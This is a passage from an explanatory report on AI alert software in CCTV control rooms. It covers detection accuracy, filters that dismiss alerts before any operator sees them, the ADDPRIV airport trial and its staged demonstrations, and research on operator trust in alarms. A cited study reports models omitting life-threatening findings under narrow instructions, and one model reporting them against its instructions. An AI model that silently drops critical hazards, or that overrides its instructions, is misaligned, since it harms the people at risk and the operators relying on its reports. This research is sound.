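InstructBLIP answered yes to most things, as the third column shows, which makes its other results look better than they are. On the frames the researchers checked by hand, discrimination (*d′*) was between about 0.7 and 0.9 for all four models. The models therefore differed mainly in how readily they said yes, like one mediocre detector set to four thresholds. Single frames are a hard test, since a still picture of a hug can look like a fight. A fight also lasts for many frames, and one correct answer may be enough to alert the operator. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in two-thirds of the crime videos,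 but in only 23% of those that involved a shooting.

The last column is the most relevant to a quiet control room. At one frame per second, a rate of 0.07% gives two to three false answers per camera-hour for each question. Many would probably come in bunches, and requiring confirmation over several frames would remove some, but the looser threshold in the invented control room allowed only 0.1 false alerts per camera-hour.

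The wording of the question can also act as an unintended threshold. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the event, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames. The software treated this as no alert, and the share of event frames it flagged dropped to 17%. The effect of rewording a question is harder to predict than that of changing a numerical threshold, where an engineer knows whether the software will flag more frames or fewer.

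Larger models would probably do better, but speed is a problem even for small ones. Qwen2.5-VL took about 23 minutes to process 156 minutes of video with one question per frame. At that rate, one machine could keep up with nearly seven cameras, and 200 cameras would need about 30 machines. Asking 13 questions per frame would multiply the work again. Running a simple detector on every feed and using the vision-language model only to check alerts takes much less computing.

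### Dismissing alerts before anyone sees them

Companies now sell second-stage filters as a way to reduce false alerts. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* describes a vision-language model that checks alerts before they reach an operator. The alerts come from simpler rules, such as one that triggers when somebody crosses a line. A filter like this can dismiss an alert without anyone seeing the clip.

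The Indian company CMS Info Systems says it processes more than a million alerts a day from more than 350,000 cameras at 50,000 sites (Sharma, 2026, *Cameras that see, compute and assist with AI-powered intelligence*). That is about three alerts per camera per day, or 0.12 per camera-hour. Reviewing each alert for ten seconds would take about 350 eight-hour shifts every day. Sharma also reports that an AI layer analyses nearly 90% of the information gathered in less than four seconds. Software can analyse an alert and still pass it on, so this is not the share of alerts it dismisses. A CMS Info Systems brochure, *HAWKAI* (2025), mentions checking fire alerts to "filter out false triggers", but neither source gives the share of alerts that staff never see.

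Milestone Systems' *Genesis Security Reduces False Alarms by 62%* (2026) reports that operators at Genesis, a security company in Puerto Rico, used to receive more than 96,000 alerts a day from motion-detection software. A filter from the company Actuate cut this to about 37,000, which is still 26 a minute across the whole operation. The press release treats the other 59,000 as false alarms but does not explain how anyone established that. The 62% is the reduction in all alerts, so it would include any alerts about real intrusions that the filter removed.

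A good filter can be a better choice than a stricter threshold. Suppose the invented control room keeps its looser threshold and adds a filter that passes 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Operators would get about 19 alerts per shift, the same as with the stricter threshold, but 3.4 of them would concern real events instead of 2.8. Overall sensitivity is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of real alerts that the filter passes, here 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. A filter can't raise overall sensitivity above the detector's, because it can't recover events that the detector missed.

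It is hard to check whether the filter really passes 95% of real alerts, because operators can report false alerts that get through but not real ones they never received. Someone would have to review a large random sample of dismissed alerts. If a reviewer at Genesis checked 300 and found no real event, up to 1% of the dismissed alerts, or as many as 590 a day, could still plausibly be real.

### Hazards outside the instructions

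Vision-language models can describe much more than the events a customer has asked about. A model checking for a fight could also mention a fire. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models mention things they were not asked about. Its main experiment used 64 written descriptions of medical scans, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure.

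When told to report everything significant, four models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. They mentioned it in between 8% and 53% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, and never when told to report only the nodule. Shin also put a yellow star on chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The effect resembles the inattentional blindness of people who miss a gorilla while counting passes, but the cause is probably different, since the models could report the star when the instructions allowed it.

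More capable models did not reliably do better. With either narrow instruction, GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding from every usable answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from nearly every one. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even though some of the instructions told it not to. Shin ran these tests in June 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

A model that reports only the nodule when told to is following its instructions, so "blindness" is a slightly unfair word, though Shin argues that the patient is in just as much danger. The experiments did not use surveillance footage, and the models left out less in a similar test with written driving scenes, where the hazards were more obvious. But some surveillance software restricts a model's answers more than Shin did. Cavasin and colleagues allowed only yes or no, so a model asked about fighting could not report a fire it detected.

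As a remedy, Shin also had another model check the same case for anything important that the report had left out. In 24 cases this recovered every omitted finding. It also raised false alerts in three of 24 cases that had no hidden danger, though none of the three reported a nonexistent emergency.

In a control room, the benefit would depend on how much footage the extra model checked. The invented room's 1,600 camera-hours contain 384,000 15-second clips. If the extra model raised false alerts as often as it did on the medical cases, checking every clip would add about 48,000 false alerts per shift. Checking only the clips that already have an alert would add about 20, which operators could manage. But if a man collapsed in front of a camera that had produced no alert, the extra model would not check the footage.

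## Replacing the video wall with text alerts and clips

The best-documented attempt to replace a video wall with alerts took place at a European airport and railway station in the early 2010s. The sociologist Daniel Neyland followed the project for three years and describes it in *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (2019). He gives the organisations invented names, but the grant number in his acknowledgements also appears on a leaflet from the ADDPRIV project, *Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance*. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists the test sites as Linate airport in Milan and Villaverde Alto, a commuter station in Madrid.

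A Spanish consultancy ran the project with €2.8 million of EU money. Its partners included a technology company, the two transport operators, and computer scientists from a British and a Polish university. The consultancy asked Neyland to assess the ethics of the software, so he was both a member of the project and its observer. A data protection official asked how he could stay impartial. But his account criticizes both the project and his own part in it, which makes it easier to trust.

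The project had three aims, which the consultancy presented as a way to protect travellers' privacy:

- Operators would see less, because the software would show them only relevant pictures.
- The control room would store less, because the software would automatically delete everything else, perhaps 95% of the footage.
- The team would develop no new algorithms, so that the project would not itself expand algorithmic surveillance.

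The third aim was in doubt from the start. CORDIS lists new algorithms for finding a suspicious person on other cameras as part of the project's official objective. For detecting events, the team took software from an earlier EU project, INDECT, and expected to add it to the new system with little work, but it needed tens of hours of adjustment for each site. The project's ethics board, which included data protection officials and privacy campaigners, asked how far an algorithm could change before it counted as a new one, and the team never settled the question.

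The transport operators and the computer scientists agreed on three types of event for the software to detect: abandoned luggage, people moving the wrong way through places such as station exits, and people entering forbidden areas such as railway tracks or closed offices. The list did not include fights or medical emergencies.

A German project shows why a longer list would have been difficult. Neyland and Möllers report that the project's researchers first wanted software that could tell dangerous behaviour from safe. But two people walking towards each other might be about to sell drugs or have a chat, and the police officers on the team could not turn what they knew from experience into rules precise enough for a program. The researchers settled for flagging anyone who moved very differently from most people in the same space.

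### A screen with no live pictures

The first design had no general view. When the software detected one of the three events, a line of text appeared on the operator's screen. The operator could click on it to watch the few seconds of video that had triggered the alert, then ignore it or respond, for example by sending a security guard to look at the bag. Finally, the operator tagged the video as relevant or irrelevant. The system would store relevant video and delete the rest.

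An operator who used the tag to dismiss an alert therefore also marked the footage for deletion. In a conventional control room these decisions are separate, so an operator who dismisses a radio call about a bag can change their mind an hour later and search the recording.

Operators and their managers objected as soon as they saw the interface. They asked how they could keep an airport secure if all they got was a picture of a bag. Neyland had watched them work and found they could ignore most pictures because what was happening was obvious. They were skilled at noticing the few ambiguous ones and working out what was happening from whatever else they could see. For a bag, they wanted to know who had left it and when, who that person had been with, and where they had gone.

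The interface showed operators a closely cropped picture of the bag with a red box around it. The picture might confirm that the object was a bag, but it gave them little help with the decision they had to make.

The team responded to the objection by giving operators more footage of the events the software had already detected, rather than restoring some live pictures. The extra footage answered the questions about the bag's owner, but operators still could not look at a camera that had produced no alert.

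### Tracing the owner of a bag

The computer scientists at the British university had been working on a suitable tool, called route reconstruction, in a previous project. It searched footage from before and after an alert to trace where a person or object had come from and gone next. Neyland describes it as a later addition, developed in response to the operators' complaints. But the official objective already included retrieving pictures from before and after an event, so the complaints may have affected how the tool worked more than whether the project had one.

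The tool needed a lot of preparation. The team measured the area each camera covered so that the software could convert a person's size on the screen into centimetres, using 11 coefficients for things like the camera's angle and zoom. The software also needed a database of the routes people usually took through the building and how long they took to walk between cameras.

When an operator wanted to trace a bag's owner, the software started from the owner's size, speed and direction in the alert. It estimated which camera the person had probably passed earlier and when, then searched that camera's footage for people of matching size. According to CORDIS, it also compared their appearance. The operator received a branching diagram of possible matches and tagged each as relevant or irrelevant. From a relevant match, the search could continue to the next camera. It could also run forwards in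 time to find where the owner went after leaving the bag.

Timing narrows the search. Suppose two cameras are 60 metres apart and the owner walks at 1.5 metres per second. The software should look about 40 seconds earlier, and allowing ten seconds either way leaves 20 seconds of footage to search. If 30 people a minute walk past, that means about ten candidates, and the software can narrow these down further by size and appearance. Errors add up along the route. If the software's first choice is right nine times out of ten at each camera, it will be right at four cameras in a row only about 66% of the time, which is a good reason to have an operator check each match.

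Route reconstruction gave operators much of what they had asked for, but it also brought back data that the project had promised to reduce. The software couldn't predict which passenger would leave a bag, so it had to keep footage of everyone for as long as an operator might want to trace somebody, which the team set at 24 hours during testing. It also generated new data on each person's size, speed and direction. An operator looking for a bag's owner might now see pictures of several strangers who happened to be the right size and in the right place.

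Data protection officials on the ethics board asked whether the system needed more prior data than before, whether it profiled people, and how long it would keep measurements of a suspect's features. The computer scientists made sure that nobody could load a person's details into the system beforehand, and arranged for the measurements to be deleted along with the video. The project could reasonably claim to store less video, since it kept footage for 24 hours compared with 30 days in Aulnay, but not to collect less information about the people in it.

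### The live test at the airport

The team wanted to show operators that the software was at least as good as they were at finding abandoned luggage. Operators had told the team that they flagged about one suspicious item an hour, so the computer scientists expected about six alerts when they connected the software to the airport's live cameras for six hours, but it produced 2,654.

That is one alert every eight seconds. An operator who spent ten seconds on each would need more than seven hours to check six hours of alerts, so the backlog would grow even without breaks or other work. At 30 seconds each, which would leave time for a little route reconstruction, checking them would take 22 hours and keep nearly four operators busy.

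The computer scientists subtracted the expected six real events from the 2,654 alerts and assumed that the remaining 2,648 or so were false. That would make the precision 0.2%, or one real event in every 442 alerts. The team could not measure the software's accuracy because there were too many alerts for anyone to go through. The sensitivity is also unknown, because nobody established whether the alerts included the items that operators would have flagged. The expected six was only an estimate of what operators usually noticed, and passengers may have left many more bags unattended for a minute or two. Some of the alerts that the team counted as false may therefore have been correct under the software's rule.

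The alert rate per camera depends on how many cameras were running. CORDIS mentions nine cameras in the airport tests, though not in connection with these six hours. If there were nine, the software raised 49 alerts per camera-hour. With 100 cameras, it would still have raised more than four per camera-hour, over 40 times the rate at the looser threshold in the invented control room described earlier.

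When the team later checked a random sample, they found that the software had mistaken reflections, sections of wall, a couple embracing and a person reading a departure board for abandoned luggage. Neyland's article on the same project describes how the software detected objects, which helps explain the reflections. It compared each picture with a model of the background called a Gaussian mixture, which represents the usual colours at each point as a set of bell curves. The software treated anything that didn't fit as a new object, then used about 200 features to classify it as a person, a bag or something harmless like a cleaner's trolley. Sunlight on a polished floor changes the colours there, so the software could detect the glare as an object and then classify it as a bag.

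Low cameras and crowds caused further errors, because people's legs blocked the view of their luggage. In one picture, only a person's head stood out from the background. The software classified the head as a whole person, estimated from its small size that the person was far away, and placed them in a forbidden area. The sections of wall were harder to explain, since walls should have been part of the background model.

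This software is old. The EU issued its call for proposals in 2010, and the project's own *Report assessing the likely impact of this system on end user organisations* (McCarthy, O'Mahony and Neyland, 2014) dates from February 2014. Detectors have changed a great deal since then. Those in Dumitru and Spînu's system, for example, learn what objects look like from labelled pictures instead of looking for changes from an empty scene, so they should be much less likely to mistake a wall for a suitcase. The figure of 2,654 is therefore a poor guide to how many false alerts current software would raise.

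Better detection would make the interface more usable but would not resolve the operators' original objection. If newer software avoided 99% of the presumed false alerts and found all six real items, operators would get about 32 alerts in six hours, or one every 11 minutes, which they could easily check. But each alert would still show a bag without its owner unless the interface also provided earlier footage.

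The test also does not show how operators would have coped with the alerts, because the software ran alongside normal surveillance and no operator had to work through its output while guarding the airport.

### How staged footage hid the errors

Before the live test, Neyland had shown the software to data protection officials, politicians, academics and civil liberties groups. He used recordings in which project members acted out suspicious behaviour, because airport passengers had not consented to appear in demonstrations. He told his audiences that the footage was staged, but believed it gave a more or less realistic picture of what the software could do.

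After the test, he learned from the computer scientists how much the choice of footage had helped. The software worked best at 15 frames per second, with a high camera, steady lighting, no shiny floors and few people or bags, and the recordings met these conditions. His audiences had therefore been discussing the ethics of a system that worked, when the most pressing problem might have been a system that made errors, such as flagging embracing couples as luggage.

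The project's funders were due to see the software within weeks. At a tense meeting, one computer scientist suggested using recorded data and then asked the coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?" The coordinator decided to show an "idealised" recording of both the footage and the software's responses at the railway station demonstration. The computer scientists could keep recording until the responses were right and leave out any errors. The coordinator planned to tell the funders there wasn't time to set up the system at a second site.

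The airport demonstration had to be live, so the team looked for conditions in which the software would succeed. They chose a quiet time of day and arranged for an airport employee to leave a bag. They tried wrapping luggage in bright yellow paper, which made no clear difference. Eventually they found one small area where the software reliably detected an abandoned bag. They discussed marking the exact spot with tape that the camera couldn't see, and the employee rehearsed for two days.

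Neyland objected that this was inconsistent with a project that was supposed to be transparent. The team agreed to tell the funders that the person was an employee and the event was staged, and to instruct the employee in front of them. The software then detected the bag. This was a fair demonstration that the software could work under favourable conditions, but it gave no information about false alerts elsewhere in the airport.

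The German researchers' own demonstration went worse. A professor lifted a painting from its easel to trigger an alert in front of funders, police officers and security companies, but no alert came. The researchers later suggested that an error as small as a missing hyphen could have stopped one part of the system from reading another's messages. During the preparations, cameras tied up with string had shaken so much that the software treated the whole picture as moving.

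ADDPRIV's official record on CORDIS is much more favourable than Neyland's book. It describes technology that can identify irrelevant footage "in a precise and reliable manner" and reports that the team found and solved several issues during testing at Linate, but it doesn't mention the 2,654 alerts. The consultancy's document for investors forecast growth in the surveillance market and listed 44 competitors as inferior, but left out the software's technical problems. A prospective buyer would have learned little from either document about what operating the system would be like.

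### Automatic deletion

The team also had trouble with the promise to store less data. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's route to it, and the data can remain on the drive until something overwrites them. The computer scientists thought ordinary deletion would be enough. The ethics board and the consultancy wanted the footage to be irretrievable. The consultancy hoped to sell the deletion system to companies that had to comply with new EU data rules.

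The team designed one program to select footage for deletion, another to overwrite it and check the result, and a third to keep a log. An administrator could use the log to compare the amount deleted with the amount filmed. CORDIS describes a later arrangement with three drives. Two took turns storing the incoming video for 24 hours each. While one recorded, the system copied any relevant frames from the other to the third, permanent drive, then erased the drive it had copied from.

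In tests at the airport, automatic deletion left some frames and measurements behind. The log repeatedly showed partial failure, and without it the team might have believed that the footage was gone. The computer scientists could remove whole files with ordinary deletion, which was insecure, or by corrupting the data manually, which took more work. They did not get secure deletion to run reliably and automatically.

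Even if deletion had worked perfectly, it would have depended on the software picking out the right footage. False alerts make the system keep too much. If each of the 2,654 alerts came with a ten-second clip and none overlapped, the clips would total more than seven hours. With 24 cameras or fewer, that would be more than 5% of everything filmed during the test, so the system would miss its target of deleting 95% until operators had reviewed and dismissed enough clips.

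When the software misses an incident, operators get no clip to review, so they can't correct the error. If a thief takes a bag and the software raises no alert, the footage is deleted after 24 hours. If the victim reports the theft two days later, investigators can't retrieve it, whereas in Aulnay they could still request the recording. Deletion also makes misses harder to count, because finding them requires the deleted footage.

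## How the operator's job changes

The airport operators who objected to seeing only a picture of a bag were used to choosing where to look and how long to watch. With an alert-driven interface, the software determines both, and the operator's job becomes clearing a queue of clips.

### What operators do with a general view

Luff and Heath (1999) found in *Surveying the Scene* that staff in London Underground control rooms actively survey the stations, although watching a video wall looks passive from the outside. *Configuring Spaces* (Heath, Luff and Svensson, 2005) describes how metro staff arrange their views to make sense of what passengers are doing, then coordinate a response.

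*Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019) gives more concrete examples from interviews with ten operators in a council control room in northern England. Baillie works there too, which may have made colleagues more candid and the account more sympathetic. One operator saw a youngster stand on a mobility scooter and ride it down the high street at 2 a.m., then meet a man in a car park and start shoving the scooter into a van with him. When the operator reported this, the police control room asked what made it look stolen. Another operator described a colleague who noticed a girl walking quickly and looking upset, and tracked her on camera; a man who had raped her was following her.

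Operators often use local knowledge to decide where to look. If they see a known shoplifter near the shops, they follow him on camera and warn everyone on the shop radio. Local police officers drop in to tell them what has been happening in town. When operators hear about a fight outside a pub on the police radio, they can press one button to swing the camera to a saved position. They need to be quick because the police will want to know who started it.

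For *Life through a Lens* (2016), Smith spent about 320 hours in British control rooms between 2005 and 2007 and found that operators came to know people they had never met. Operators learned these people's habits and made up stories about them, and one mourned a woman who had died of an overdose. This familiarity can help an operator notice that something is wrong, but it can also harden into prejudice. Smith cites an earlier study by Norris and Armstrong in which prejudice against young men, minorities and the poor largely determined where operators pointed the cameras. Baillie's operators said they chose whom to watch based on intelligence and past behaviour, but that is their own account.

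Operators' hunches are hard to turn into rules, because operators can't describe a cue to an engineer if they can't name it. Hodgetts and colleagues cite operators who speak of a "sixth sense" for trouble, and an experiment in which trained operators agreed more than untrained people did about where to look in ambiguous scenes. In another experiment, people judging threats in simulated crowds had little idea which cues they were using.

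### What an alert-driven interface takes away

The table covers the strictest design, in which operators see only alerts and clips. Many products also let them open live pictures, which avoids some of the losses.

| What operators do with a general view | With only alerts and clips |
|---|---|
| Follow a hunch to another camera | Removed |
| Keep an eye on a known person or trouble spot | Removed |
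| Check a camera after a radio call | Removed, unless the software has also raised an alert there |
| Notice the build-up to an event | Restricted to whatever the clip shows before the alert |
| Follow somebody from camera to camera | Restricted to what a tool such as route reconstruction can find |
| Use local knowledge to interpret a picture | Intact, but harder to acquire |
| Tell police and guards what is happening | Intact, but operators know less to tell them |
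| Search recordings | Intact if the system keeps the footage |

The girl in Baillie's example shows why software can't alert the operator to an event it has no category for. Software set up for abandoned luggage and forbidden areas could detect her as a person and track her down the street. But it has no rule for an upset person walking quickly, so it never calculates a score for one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because that only recovers events that scored slightly too low. A better detector would only track her more accurately. Anomaly scoring might help if her walk differed enough from the usual pattern, but many people hurry along a high street.

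Operators with a general view can see events that are missing from the software's list, and a customer can then add rules for them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process industries, where operators keep a continuous process running, but it also draws on aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also check that the machinery is working and take over when it isn't.

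These remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, and automation removes the practice that would prepare operators for them. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they develop it only through use and feedback. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have.

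An operator with ten years on the video wall may recognise the man beside the bags in a clip as a cleaner who always leaves his trolley there. A recruit who has seen only clips has had much less chance to learn this, and may never hear whether a dismissed alert was real. If Bainbridge's argument holds for cameras, alerts will work best in their first few years, and a trial with experienced operators will overstate how well they work later. This is a prediction, and Bainbridge reasoned largely from studies of industrial operators. The skill of recognising trouble in a street may fade more slowly than the fine timing needed to steady a chemical process.

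Operators also need recent knowledge of what they are monitoring. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. The operators Le Goff observed near Paris did much the same with their sweep at the start of a shift. Operators cannot do this sweep on an interface with no general view.

Bainbridge argues that automatic alarms have to watch for rare events because people can't do so for more than about half an hour, though later evidence suggests this limit is too strict. The alarm system can itself fail, and operators in an alert-only room may not notice, because a broken detector and a quiet night both produce an empty queue. With a video wall, somebody might see an abandoned bag and wonder why no alert had come.

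### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the monitored place, what it means and what may happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how it changes when software takes over decisions. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make a choice. The participants had different amounts of control, and the expert system later failed. Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and people who kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

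Passive monitoring mainly reduced understanding. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) summarises the finding that a passive monitor may still perceive the basic facts but understand less of what they mean. The airport operators made a similar complaint about the bag.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task with different amounts of automation, which failed several times. Having the computer carry out decisions helped while the automation worked but slowed recovery after it failed. But people had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer chose between options for them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies have systematically compared degrees of automation, and that their results are mixed.

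Two differences call for caution in applying these experiments to camera operators. First, the participants were running a system and had to take over when its automation failed, whereas a camera operator has never controlled the street. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates a control loop, in which a person can act on a system, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of it, and reads Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the information loop. Camera operators can still lose that awareness. Second, the participants had a failure to respond to, whereas software that misses a theft gives the operator no sign that anything has gone wrong.

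The other reason is that operators with a video wall already know little about what most cameras show. The two operators in Dundee spent nearly all their viewing time on a single screen. Removing the wall therefore reduces awareness most in the few places operators follow closely, and hardly at all for a car park nobody has checked all week. An accurate alert would increase the operator's awareness of that car park.

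Each alert also shows the operator a new scene. Hodgetts and colleagues explain that switching cameras reduces situation awareness until the operator has worked out what is happening in the new picture. In a simulated military surveillance task, people made decisions more slowly after an interruption, and the slowing lasted longer when they had more to do. Operators at a video wall also switch cameras often, but they usually know why they chose the next one.

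### Pace, timing and tags

Clearing a queue means working at a speed the software sets. The looser threshold in the invented control room produced about 20 alerts an hour from 200 cameras, so 1,000 cameras would produce about 100. If one operator handles them all and spends 30 seconds on each, the work fills 83% of the time. When alerts arrive at random and each takes the same time *t*, the average wait before the operator opens one is

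*W* = *ρt* / 2(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy. At 30 seconds per alert, the average wait is 75 seconds. At 33 seconds, it is about three minutes. At 36 seconds, the operator is busy all the time and the backlog keeps growing. An operator who pauses to wonder who left a bag therefore delays every alert behind it, and the first thing to go under pressure will probably be the extra look that a doubtful clip needs.

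An alert system can also time the operator by recording when each alert arrived, when the operator opened it and what they decided. Le Goff's operators typed their own log, which could not show how long they had looked at a quiet street. Managers could use the recorded times to spot a backlog and bring in help, or to rank staff by speed. Ranking by speed would reward quick dismissals, since a careless dismissal takes the same click as a correct one. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in plants that made operators keep a log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

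A third use of the queue is to improve the software. When operators tag an alert as real or false, they produce the kind of labelled example that detectors learn from. This adds training the software to their job, whether or not they are paid for it. The anomaly system that Idrees and colleagues were developing also learned from people's judgements.

Operators who tag alerts in a hurry can train the software on wrong labels. In the invented control room, only 3.6 of the 164 alerts in an average shift are real, so one mistaken dismissal mislabels more than a quarter of that shift's real examples. Tags can train the software to stop flagging pigeons, but they include no examples of the thefts it missed.

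### Whether alerts free time for judgement

Companies that sell alerts argue that the alerts remove the dull part of the job and keep the part that needs a person. Norton, who works for Milestone Systems, writes that operators will spend less time on routine activity and have more chances to use their experience and judgement. Norton offers no measurements of how operators spend the time saved.

There is good independent evidence that the existing job is tedious. In a 2004 study by Smith, cited by Hodgetts and colleagues, operators on a college campus watched 11 cameras around the clock and detected no incident in three weeks. They passed the time with newspapers and crosswords. In another study, operators said they needed frequent breaks to avoid "going wappy". A few accurate alerts a shift would clearly improve the job for people in that position, who do little skilled watching that alerts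 could replace.

The operators in Baillie's study also liked some automation. Software makes a camera above a multi-storey car park zoom in on moving objects and follow them. Operators notice the movement on the video wall, and one said the camera had helped to spot people standing on the edge of the fourth floor. Another called it "pigeon cam", because it follows pigeons and spiders and spins round when it rains. The operators thought it would be useless on the high street, where too much moves. This evidence favours adding prompts to a general view, but the room kept its video wall and had only two such cameras.

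Alerts can spare operators from watching an empty street without making the job more interesting. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study in which industrial operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had a rich pattern of activities, a good interface and a process they could control. A queue of 160 false alerts gives operators more to do than a silent screen, but not much variety. An accurate queue could make the job more upsetting. Smith's operators found it distressing to watch assaults and suicides they could do nothing to stop, and one complained of never picking up good things on the cameras. If the software removed everything harmless, such scenes would make up more of what operators see.

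Whether operators keep the time that alerts save depends largely on staffing. Baillie's control room has two operators and a supervisor on each shift, and they must answer emergency alarms from more than 4,000 elderly, disabled and vulnerable people before they attend to the cameras. Alert software could monitor the streets while everyone is on the telephone. But it would also let a manager remove one of the operators or double the number of cameras, and either change would take away the time gained for judgement. Bainbridge argues, however, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

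Gadget's *CAP AI cameras look beyond security* describes a large operation of this kind. CAP, a non-profit security provider in Johannesburg, says it monitors almost 5,000 cameras, and that software picks out events for trained operators to check and assess in context. In six months it connected 1,000 cameras in Britain and the United States, and it expects its overseas business to create jobs in South Africa. The article does not give the number of operators who check the alerts or the time they have for each. If operators in Johannesburg check streets in Britain, they will have to judge what they see without the local knowledge that Baillie's operators relied on.

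## False alerts and how operators respond to them

Operators who review a queue of clips soon learn that few of them matter. At the looser threshold in the 200-camera example, 98% of alerts are false, and the operator watches about 45 clips for every real event. This could cause a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. Experiments have repeatedly produced this effect, but it depends a lot on whether people can check an alarm and how busy they are.

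### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* why different errors should damage each kind of trust. To decide whether to act on an alert, an operator needs to know how often alerts are true, which is the precision. To decide whether to leave a camera alone when it has raised no alert, the operator needs to know how often nothing is wrong in such cases. False alerts lower the precision, so they should reduce compliance, while missed events make the absence of an alert less trustworthy, so they should reduce reliance.

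In the 100-camera example from the start, only one alert in ten is right, so an operator has good reason to doubt alerts. Silence is right more than 99.99% of the time, mostly because events are so rare, so the operator appears to have little reason to doubt it. Any given minute has a one in 7,200 chance of containing an event, and without an alert the chance is still about one in 36,000.

When the software gives no alert, operators with a video wall can look at other cameras if they suspect it has missed something. Those who see only alerts and clips have to rely on the software even if they distrust it, so false alerts can change only how they treat the clips.

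### How false alerts can damage both

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two kinds of trust are separate. They asked 32 students to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 30-second trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm. The other three had a voice alarm, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third.

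| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms in 80 trials | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures the alarm missed | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Seconds to respond after a true alarm | 0.91 (same trials) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with a perfect system. They were also slower than students with no alarm. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably double-checking the gauge rather than ignoring the spoken alarm. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

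The alarm that gave false alerts never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alert. Surprisingly, their tracking error before any alarm sounded was about twice that of students with a perfect alarm or no alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge anyway. Misses had a narrower effect, since students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge more but responded to its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect alarm.

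Both imperfect alarms were right in 48 of 80 trials, and the one that raised false alarms harmed detection more. But with about eight people per group, the difference in tracking error between the two alarms could be due to chance.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is bad. Wiczorek and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 60 students, who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each picture, a red or green light showed whether the software had detected a 3. The students learned afterwards whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. In two of the groups, green lights were correct 90% of the time. Students relied on these green lights when 95% of red lights were correct, but behaved as if the green lights were not there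 when only 75% of red lights were correct. Since misses were just as visible, the idea that false alarms are easier to notice can't fully explain why students disregarded the green lights.

The students in all four groups of that experiment would also have done better by simply obeying the lights.

In a room that keeps its video wall, it might even be useful for operators to rely somewhat less on the software, because distrust gives them a reason to look around. Looking around takes extra time, as it did for the students using the joystick.

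### Responding about as often as alarms are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, such as a quarter when a quarter were true. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

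Matching feels like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share *p* of alarms are true and a person responds to a random share *q*, the share of correct decisions is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* at 25%, matching gives 62.5% correct decisions and ignoring every alarm gives 75%, but ignoring every alarm also misses every emergency. If a missed emergency is worse than three wasted responses, the person should respond to every alarm. Matching is never better than both responding to every alarm and ignoring every alarm. In the 100-camera example, 16 of the 160 alerts are real events. An operator who matched would act on 16 alerts and, on average, catch fewer than two of those events.

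### What changes when people can check

Camera operators are probably in a better position than Bliss's students were, because they can check an alert by watching the clip that comes with it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much this kind of check helps. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged. The alarm's sensitivity was always 80%, but the researchers varied how common faulty containers were, so its precision ranged from 10% to 90%.

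In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them. When 10% of alarms were true, participants ended up responding to about 16% of the alarms.

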